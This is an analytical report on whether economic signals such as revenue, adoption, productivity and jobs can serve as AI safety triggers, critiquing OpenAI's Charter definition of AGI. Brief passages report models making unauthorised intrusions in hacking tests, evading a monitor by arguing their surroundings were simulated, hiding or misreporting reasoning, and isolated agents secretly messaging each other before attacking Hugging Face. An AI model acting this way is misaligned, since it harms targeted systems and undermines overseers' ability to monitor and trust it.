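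| Misuse by a customer | No, but more users make it likelier | Released | Only as a rough guide to the number of users |
| Theft of a model | No | Trained | No |
| Unauthorised actions by a model | No | Trained, during testing | No |
| Runaway automation of AI research | No | Used internally | No |
| Seizure of political or military power | No | Used internally | No |

The table lists concentration of power twice because a company can gain it by selling to everyone, while a government or a small group might gain it by keeping a powerful system to itself. Sales figures would provide warning only in the first case.

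Risks that depend on wide use of AI tend to build up over years, and people can reverse some of the harm, at some expense. A government can support displaced workers or break up a monopoly after the harm has begun, but it can't recover a stolen model once copies have spread. Economic triggers therefore work best for risks where a late response does the least damage.

### Why developers test for dangerous abilities

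The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and 2024 mostly use thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A developer can test for these capabilities during training or before release, so it has time to tighten security or hold the model back. It can also use the results to choose precautions, such as strict controls on biological questions if the model can help make a pathogen. Learning that revenue has passed $100 billion doesn't help a company identify which danger to protect against.

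Models' uneven abilities are another reason to test each danger separately. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes measuring that unevenness directly.

Defenders of economic signals can reply that dangerous-capability tests miss things too. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the four intrusions. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. One set of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Mills's sources also describe advanced models that hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

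Most of these failures concern how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. The intrusions took place in tests of hacking ability, which the models plainly had. A threshold on that ability could have led Anthropic to isolate the tests properly, even though the company did not foresee how the models would behave.

Tests of automated AI research have a more basic weakness, which is that they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, all of Anthropic's tests in this area were close to that point. Developers may then fall back on asking their staff how much the models help. METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was low. The staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR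 research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially without fully automating it.

Waiting for revenue or growth wouldn't solve this, but records of internal use could help. If a developer's tests suggest that a model contributes little to AI research, but the developer's researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of it every day, an outside examiner has good reason to doubt the tests.

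## Whether "most economically valuable work" can be measured

Even if the Charter's definition refers only to ability, two careful examiners could reach opposite verdicts on the same system because they might disagree about what OpenAI meant by "highly autonomous", "outperform", "most" and "economically valuable work".

### How much supervision "highly autonomous" allows

A system might count as highly autonomous if it can finish a job from the instructions a new employee would get. A stricter test could require it to work out what needs doing, as a manager does. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions, bases its standard partly on how long the work takes. The AI must be able to handle "complex, months-long projects", so a system that needed new instructions every morning would presumably fail.

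An examiner could also measure how much human time a task still takes. If a person spends ten minutes checking work that used to take eight hours, the task still takes about 2% of the original human time. The system would pass if the limit were 5% and fail if it were 1%. The examiner would also have to decide whether to count checks done only because the law requires them, such as an auditor's signature.

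A strict reading of "highly autonomous" is risky in a safety trigger. A system could be dangerous well before it met that standard, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can supervise it.

### Better than whom, and at what cost

Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions like the Charter's could compare AI with the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or an average of all humanity. An AI that keeps books better than 60% of bookkeepers outperforms the median bookkeeper but not one at the 90th percentile. METR's briefing requires "an expert level". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the research organisation RAND, requires AI only to "match or exceed humans".

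The result also depends on which tools the human competitor may use. If a bookkeeper may use the same AI system, the system can hardly win, because the bookkeeper can hand in the system's work unchanged or correct its mistakes. By that standard, AI would outperform people only once their corrections made its work worse.

The Charter doesn't mention cost, unlike the definition in Grace and colleagues' survey. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that even the human side of a cost comparison is open to argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's highest-scoring run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts before bonuses.

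ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the energy a participant's brain uses at about 0.067 cents per game, roughly 1/19,000 of the fee. It considers this a closer comparison with AI. For an economic definition, the fee is the better comparison because employers pay for people's time.

### Most of what

"Most" could refer to tasks or to whole jobs. If 100 jobs each consist of ten different tasks, and an AI can do nine of the ten in every job, it can do 90% of the tasks but can't do any of the jobs in full.

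Even people who agree to count tasks can weight them equally, by hours, or by wages. The invented economy below has only five tasks.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 20 | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Customer support | 15 | $20 | $300 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 20 | $25 | $500 | Yes |
| Nursing | 25 | $40 | $1,000 | No |
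| Management | 20 | $90 | $1,800 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $4,000 | |

The AI outperforms people at three of the five tasks (60%), and those tasks take up 55% of the hours, so it passes by both task count and hours. But they account for only $1,200 of the $4,000 in wages (30%), so it fails by wage bill.

The task count is the easiest of these measures to manipulate. If someone splits nursing into giving medicine, dressing wounds and taking patients' histories, the economy has seven tasks and the AI's share of tasks drops to 43%. The split doesn't affect its shares of hours or wages. But wages can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If nurses' pay doubled, the AI's share of the wage bill would fall from 30% to 24%.

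The result also depends on whether the AI must outperform median or expert workers. If the examiner requires expert performance, and the AI beats the median bookkeeper but not an expert one, bookkeeping no longer counts. The AI then fails by all three measures, covering only 40% of tasks, 35% of hours and 17.5% of wages.

"Most" usually means more than half, which is the threshold in Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test. METR uses "the vast majority" in its briefing. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, forecasters and risk researchers often use a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. It cites *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) as an example of work with such thresholds.

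### Which work counts

The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, but many later definitions do. METR's briefing covers only non-physical work, and Negele and colleagues consider only "cognitive work".

Whether a definition counts physical tasks could by itself determine whether an AI meets it. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an analysis that used the language model GPT-4o to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. If that is right, an AI that did every remote task perfectly would satisfy most definitions limited to office work, but fall far short of "most" work if physical tasks counted equally. Weighting tasks by wages would probably raise the 34%, since remote jobs tend to pay well, but not necessarily above half.

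Unpaid work raises a similar problem. Caring for a child at home has economic value, as anyone who has hired a nanny knows, but it doesn't appear in a wage bill. Suppose people in the invented economy also do 50 hours of unpaid care a week, which the AI can't do, and the examiner values it at $20 an hour. The AI's scores would then depend on the range of work as follows:

| Work included | By number of tasks | By hours | By wages |
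|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Paid work except nursing, the only physical task | 75% | 73% | 40% |
| All paid work and unpaid care | 50% | 37% | 24% |

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more general objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and "what societies choose to reward", and asked why economic value should define general intelligence at all. A regulator could answer that the trigger is about AI's effects on society, not the nature of intelligence. That answer is reasonable for job losses, but less so for cyberattacks.

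### How mastering a task changes its weight

Another problem with weights based on wages or spending is that they change when AI succeeds. As machines make a task cheaper, the share of money people spend on it rises or falls depending on the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper.

If the elasticity is below one, buyers switch reluctantly because they need both things. Cheap legal drafting, for example, doesn't remove the need for someone to argue in court. If the elasticity is above one, buyers switch readily, as a publisher might switch from human to machine translation.

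Suppose the economy has two groups of tasks, each with half of all spending. AI masters the first group, and its price falls to a fraction *p* of what it was, while the price of the second stays the same. If the elasticity is *s*, the first group's new share of spending is:

share = *p*^(1−*s*) ÷ (*p*^(1−*s*) + 1)

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in the price of the first group leads people to buy about 3.2 times as much of it, relative to the second. They pay a tenth as much for each unit, so they now spend about 32 cents on the first group for every dollar they spend on the second, and the first group's share of spending drops from 50% to 24%.

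| Elasticity | Share after a tenfold price fall | Share after a hundredfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 99% |

The AI has the same abilities in every cell of the table. Yet if AGI means being able to do more than half of all work, weighted by current spending, the AI is far above the threshold when the elasticity is 2 and far below it when the elasticity is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the AI would need to master about a third of the remaining tasks to get back to 50% after a tenfold price fall, and 45% of them after a hundredfold fall.

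Current weights also bring adoption back into the measure, because prices and spending change only when firms start using AI. A definition meant to count unused ability would then give different results for the same system depending on how many firms had bought it.

Economists don't agree on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use a value below one in a model calibrated to historical evidence. In their model, the tasks that machines can't do are "weak links" that hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others. The analysis discussed in *Comment on Barnett 2025* covers values from 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3 at the low end of that range and 300 at the high end.

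Weak links would be a particular problem for a safety trigger. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His example is an AI with superhuman software skills that someone misuses to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If software became very cheap and buyers didn't use much more of it, programming would count for less in the AGI score just as the AI became capable of such an attack.

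### Fixing the list in a base year

The simplest solution is to fix both the list of tasks and their weights in a base year, such as 2025. An AI that can do the tasks that made up half of the 2025 wage bill then scores 50%, even if prices later change. The threshold of 90% of 2025 roles fixes the list in this way. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) uses a similar method to study whether AI could fund broad cash transfers. It holds the share of tasks that AI can automate constant and assumes that no new tasks emerge, which it calls a conservative benchmark.

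The drawback is that a fixed list becomes outdated as the economy changes. Suppose that by 2035, 40% of all wages come from work that didn't exist in 2025. An AI that could do 90% of the 2025 list but none of the new work could do only 54% of 2035 work, measured by wages, even if the old tasks had kept their relative weights. The index would still be 90%, which would exaggerate how replaceable people were.

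The opposite mistake, missing an increase in danger, is more worrying for safety. Much of the new work may consist of building and supervising AI systems. If AI took over that work, the danger could increase sharply while a score based on 2025 jobs stayed the same.

Statisticians handle a similar problem in consumer price indices by updating the basket of goods at intervals and linking the new series to the old one. A regulator could do the same every few years, provided it set the revision dates in advance and never changed the list in response to a particular model's results. It could also publish one score with fixed weights and another with current weights, since a growing gap between them would show that the list needed revision.

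### How the Charter's definition scores

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether the definition has a clear revision rule, whether examiners could agree on a test result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states how much autonomy is necessary, and whether it specifies the standard of comparison.

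The Charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. Its definition is measurable in principle, but measuring it would be an enormous task. It calls for breadth but lets whoever applies it choose the occupations. It mentions autonomy without a condition that anyone could check, and compares AI with human workers without specifying their skill or cost. It also doesn't specify how the list of occupations should change over time. By comparison, *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a fixed set of ten cognitive domains and compares AI with a well-educated adult, gets "high" on three criteria and "partial" on two.

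The paper separately examines who controls each definition. For the Charter, it finds that nobody has the job of certifying that AGI has arrived, outsiders cannot appeal, and OpenAI can revise the wording without disclosing how. OpenAI also has an interest in either outcome, since an early arrival could help it raise money and a late one could postpone regulation.

These grades are the judgement of the paper's sole author, who also devised the criteria and chose the definitions. The author acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same grades. The author also counts performance "at or above human level" as enough, which is an easier standard than the Charter's "outperform". A company with money at stake could soften the definition in the same way, since even a careful reader did so in passing.

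The paper's criteria are meant to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. The paper notes that a definition meant to prompt early protective action could reasonably tolerate more false alarms. A safety trigger could therefore use a rougher definition than a contract needs, as long as its errors tend to make it fire early.

### Choices that measurement can't settle

Better statistics wouldn't remove all the disagreements. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that every definition of AGI contains choices about what matters and to whom. Besides economic value, it discusses whether to include physical tasks. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, leaves these tasks out without explaining why, even though they are no harder to test. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a test that requires a machine to go into an ordinary American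 home and make coffee.

Another choice is whether to compare AI with one person or with a group. Most tests compare a single system with a single worker, but firms and research teams achieve things that none of their members could alone. An AI might therefore outperform every engineer at a company but not the engineers working together as a company.

The selection of tasks can also hide a judgement about which tasks matter. In 2023, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that the two researchers treat arithmetic and accuracy as less important than translation or writing code, without explaining why.

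Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that even requiring a definition to be measurable is a value choice, because institutions tend to organise themselves around whatever they measure. The warning is fair, but a safety trigger has to be measurable or outsiders can't check it. Their criticism is stronger when applied to who makes these choices. They want the people AI affects to have a say, and a developer has no special authority to decide whether nursing or child care counts as valuable work.

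### Judging GPT-6 Astra without an agreed test

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led to a dispute in which nobody had made these choices. After Brockman's remarks about an AGI era, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an organisation that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

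The AGI Society therefore compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Nilsson's employment test. OpenAI's own figures for Astra ranged from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems. For some older tests, such as Turing's imitation game, the review had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. None of these percentages measures a share of economically valuable work, and there is no rule for combining them into a figure that does.

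Some results depended on what counted as the system. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, but 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize said that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

The review also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society is right that this proof is little evidence of what Astra could do alone. But someone applying the Charter, which refers to "systems", could count both models' abilities together.

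Experts who looked at the same model disagreed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

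A fixed pass mark makes a claim of AGI easier to check, but people may still reject the test. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten difficult tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester objected that several of the tasks required something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a different standard.

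### A wording that examiners could test

A regulator that wanted to use the Charter's idea could replace its wording with something like this:

*An AI system meets the threshold if it outperforms the median worker on more than half of a sample of tasks. An independent body draws the sample from computer-based work that people in the United States did for pay in 2025, so that each task's chance of selection is proportional to its share of wages. Five randomly chosen workers from the relevant occupation do each task without AI. The system gets the same instructions and files, and no human help. Graders from that occupation, who do not know who produced what, rank the results. The system outperforms the median worker if its work ranks above the third-best human result.*

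In the invented economy, nursing would be excluded and the AI would score about 40%, below the threshold. The wording deliberately omits cost because, as Kokotajlo argues, a system too expensive for employers could still be dangerous.

With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a score of 52% could mean a true figure anywhere from 47% to 57%. A company that wanted to declare AGI for commercial reasons should have to show that even the low end of the range was above half. A safety trigger should instead fire once the high end reached half, at a score of about 45%.

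If the tasks took seven hours each, as GDPval's do on average, the five workers would need 14,000 hours in total. At $50 an hour, that is $700,000 before grading. A large developer or a government could afford this. But the examining body would need to keep the tasks secret and replace any that leaked, because developers could otherwise train models on them.

Several parts of the wording remain arbitrary. The regulator could have chosen a different country or base year, and American wages reflect American institutions. The wording excludes physical work only because robots are expensive to test. The median worker is a lower bar than an expert, so the trigger fires earlier. The size of that gap depends on the occupation, since some have a much wider range of skill than others.

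The 50% figure is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous when it can do 50% of economically valuable work rather than 40% or 60%. A regulator could make the figure less arbitrary by running the test on several generations of models and recording the scores at which they first reached dangerous-capability thresholds. If models typically reached those thresholds at around 20%, a trigger set at 50% would come far too late.

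## How long economic effects trail capability

A regulator could run a test like that within weeks of a model's training. Sales, jobs and growth take longer to respond, so a trigger based on them is useful only if the lag is short enough. The lag is the time between a system first having a capability and an economic measure showing it, and it differs between measures.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, describes the usual order for technologies with many uses: capability, then adoption and investment, then productivity and jobs (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The time each step takes is much less certain. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that researchers collect data on every stage but have few theories of how each should change.

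### Why the effects take time

A system can have an ability long before it is reliable enough to use. Suppose AI saves a company $50 of staff time on each invoice, while an error that nobody notices costs $10,000. The company gains only if fewer than one invoice in 200 contains such an error. A model that gets 99% of invoices right would pass most tests of ability, but if nobody caught its mistakes, it would lose the company money.

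Reliability also tends to fall as work gets longer. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine in which models scored 67% on self-contained tasks and 24% on work with several steps. In research engineering, models scored four times as high as human experts in two-hour sessions but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Some of these results are one or two years old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

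The next delay comes from integrating the system with a firm's records, software and security rules. An agent that handles refunds needs access to the customer database, permission to move money and a log of its actions. In another of Imas and colleagues' examples, AI-run shops did worse over long periods unless developers built a lot of supporting software around the model.

Firms also have to make complementary investments, such as cleaning up their data, retraining staff and writing new procedures. Then they have to reorganise. If an agent drafts a contract in five minutes but three managers take two weeks to approve it, the customer gets it only slightly sooner.

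Regulation adds time where a licensed professional must sign off on the work or a government agency must approve the product. A country with strict rules on AI would therefore see economic effects later than a permissive one. If it used its own growth figures as a safety trigger, those rules would also delay the trigger.

Finally, economic statistics take time to produce. On November 25, 2026, the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth to an annual rate of 4.3%, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. By then the activity it covered was two to five months old. More detailed figures take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 on November 20, 2026. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and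 capital don't explain. On November 24, according to Newsroom America, the Census Bureau released a survey of about 350,000 companies that describes the economy of 2024.

### Electric motors, adoption lags and the J-curve

The usual historical comparison is with factory electrification. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in US factories. Electrification made no clear difference to manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Even then, electric motors supplied only slightly more than half of the power that drove factory machinery.

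Most of the delay came from reorganising factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to scrap a building that still worked, which slowed the change.

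Productivity in US manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of that increase. Someone who watched only productivity would have seen little effect from electrification for four decades and then a sudden acceleration.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long after a technology's invention a country first adopts it. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries, the average was 45 years, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The average is a poor guide to AI in the United States because it includes many low-income countries and many steam-age inventions. But a country can adopt a technology long before most of its firms use it, so effects on growth would come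 later than first adoption.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official productivity figures can also fall before they rise. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year, and it then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. National accounts mostly leave out the value of what the ten are building. Once the new system works, the 100 employees produce $12 million, and measured productivity rises by a third.

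Official figures understate productivity growth while firms make intangible investments in a new technology, such as training staff and reorganizing work, and overstate it when those investments pay off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investments related to computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official measure. A productivity trigger could therefore move away from its threshold just as firms were investing in AI.

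### Why old lags may not apply to AI

Electrification needed new wiring, new machines and often new buildings, whereas a chatbot needs a phone or a computer, which most people in rich countries already had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nearly 53% of people had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet.

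Unlike the electric motor, AI can also do some of the work that delays its own adoption. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, and another agent can draft the new procedures.

New companies can avoid reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI have fewer layers of management and employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. If such firms took customers from established ones, the economy could change faster than the established firms did.

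But getting access to AI is the easiest part of adopting it, and people who have access may still use it little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Approvals, contracts and office politics still move at a human pace. The historical record is a reasonable guide to the order in which AI's effects will appear, but a regulator shouldn't put David's 40-year lag, or any fraction of it, into a formula.

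### Users and revenue

The current lag depends on which capability it is measured from. ChatGPT, which could draft letters and short programs, came out in November 2022, four years ago. Agents that can work alone for hours are much newer, so today's statistics mostly reflect the effects of weaker systems.

User numbers respond fastest to new capabilities, and much of their lag comes before a model is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its abilities could not affect the number of customers. A model that a developer uses only internally never shows up in user numbers.

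Revenue begins when a model goes on sale, but it takes longer to reflect what the model can do. A subscriber may pay the same monthly fee before and after an upgrade, and large customers usually try a product before buying it for all their staff. Still, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 according to Todd's figures, which suggests a lag of months rather than years.

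### Adoption by firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the six latest surveys, as Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

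A change in the same survey's wording shows the risk of tying a trigger to adoption. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. A trigger set at 15% would have fired because of the new wording.

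The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order. The Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. Willison hopes the explanation will prevent confusion, but a business owner who uses a chatbot for emails could reasonably hesitate to report using superintelligence.

### Productivity

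In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year and would be hard to see in national figures. The survey appeared in February 2026, so it provides little evidence about the newest agents.

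US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the full year, which is close to the average since the late 1940s.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The Bureau's release did not explain the quarterly change. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the upswing began before most firms used generative AI. Output per hour also rises when a firm stops hiring and gets its existing staff to do more, with or without AI.

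GDP doesn't include some of AI's benefits. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, an amount equal to roughly half a percent of US GDP.

### Jobs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate is low, although hiring had stalled, and it is far below what a major economic shock from AI would produce. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026).

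The unemployment rate doesn't isolate AI's effect, because it also depends on interest rates, trade and immigration. It leaves out people who give up looking for work and graduates who stay at university because they can't find a first job.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI seem to be a more direct measure, and they are a small share of all layoffs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

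The true number could be higher or lower. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company efficient, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also misses jobs that firms don't refill. AI also creates jobs, and Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, which could hide a good deal of job loss elsewhere in the national total.

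When the Census Bureau asked businesses, 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

The clearest effect so far is on people starting their careers. According to studies that Imas and colleagues cite, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, mostly because firms hired fewer people, while senior employment has been stable or rising. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the first version of one of these studies in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Young workers are a small part of the labour force, so a fall of that size barely changes the unemployment rate.

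### Growth and the Takeoff Tracker

Quarterly growth is too erratic to show a small effect from AI. Brown reports annual rates ranging from 0.1% to 4.3% between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If AI had added a full percentage point, nobody could have detected it from one or two quarters.

Some growth can also come before AI's effects. When a company builds a data center, the construction counts towards GDP immediately, whether or not the models that will run there turn out to be useful. A growth trigger could therefore respond to an investment boom rather than to anything AI had done.

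Forecasts don't settle how long the lag will be. Cunningham found that the best-known academic forecasts of AI's economic effect, which range from 0.06% to 1% a year, effectively assume that AI stops improving. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but a fairly flat economy. They may have expected a long lag, or different people may have made the two sets of forecasts.

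One way to deal with the noise is to track many data series together, as the Takeoff Tracker does. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains how it works. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy was approaching explosive growth driven by automation. The lab uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology within capital. It left out the others because they were too hard to measure or could point either way. It added measures such as output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators.

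For each one, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020 and simulates how the series might have moved since then if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. At or below the 20th, it counts as contradictory evidence. When the Tracker launched in June 2026, the results were:

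| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
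| Contradictory | None |

The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Even the two strong results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulations hold each series at its 2010 level. A series that was already rising before 2020 can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise, and the lab describes both series in its notes as continuing their historical upward trend. Even without a takeoff, two or three of 12 independent indicators would be expected to reach the 80th percentile by chance.

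A real takeoff should be easier to recognise. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, a drop that no existing trend would produce.

The Tracker would confirm such a change late, partly by design. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, and it compares one-year averages to smooth out noise. If growth jumped from 3% to 10%, the one-year average would be only 6.5% six months later. The Tracker is a sensible tool for finding out whether a takeoff has happened, but it is too slow to warn of one in advance.

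### Why better agents may change little at first

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay based on the same research as *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer another explanation for the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. Developers usually test one agent at a time, but whole organisations compete in a market. An AI can therefore beat most individual workers and still lose to a company that combines their strengths.

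The paper's model separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In its main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either skill is weak:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

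Each worker alone has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 at both skills and have a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would easily beat each of them in an individual test but lose to the pair.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. More workers can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handovers. In the example, the most productive size is:

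best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

With average coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so in a large enough market, a single AI firm takes over nearly all production. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size, so Imas and colleagues think large gains in what a single agent can do may leave the structure of the economy largely unchanged.

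The cited evidence suggests that current agents coordinate poorly. In one estimate, total output rose with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents increased output by only about 40% to 60%. This estimate understates the agents' economic value because it doesn't account for how much faster a group can finish. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

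Groups of AI agents can be dangerous even when they coordinate too poorly for businesses to rely on them for ordinary projects. The paper also describes tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Whether wages move first

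In a November 2026 note summarising the research, Imas predicted that AI's impact would "likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". This is because skilled people are scarce, but a developer can copy an AI for the cost of running it. Copies increase supply and push down the price of what workers produce. In the model, introducing an AI about as good as the average person working alone cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, while all 14 people keep their jobs.

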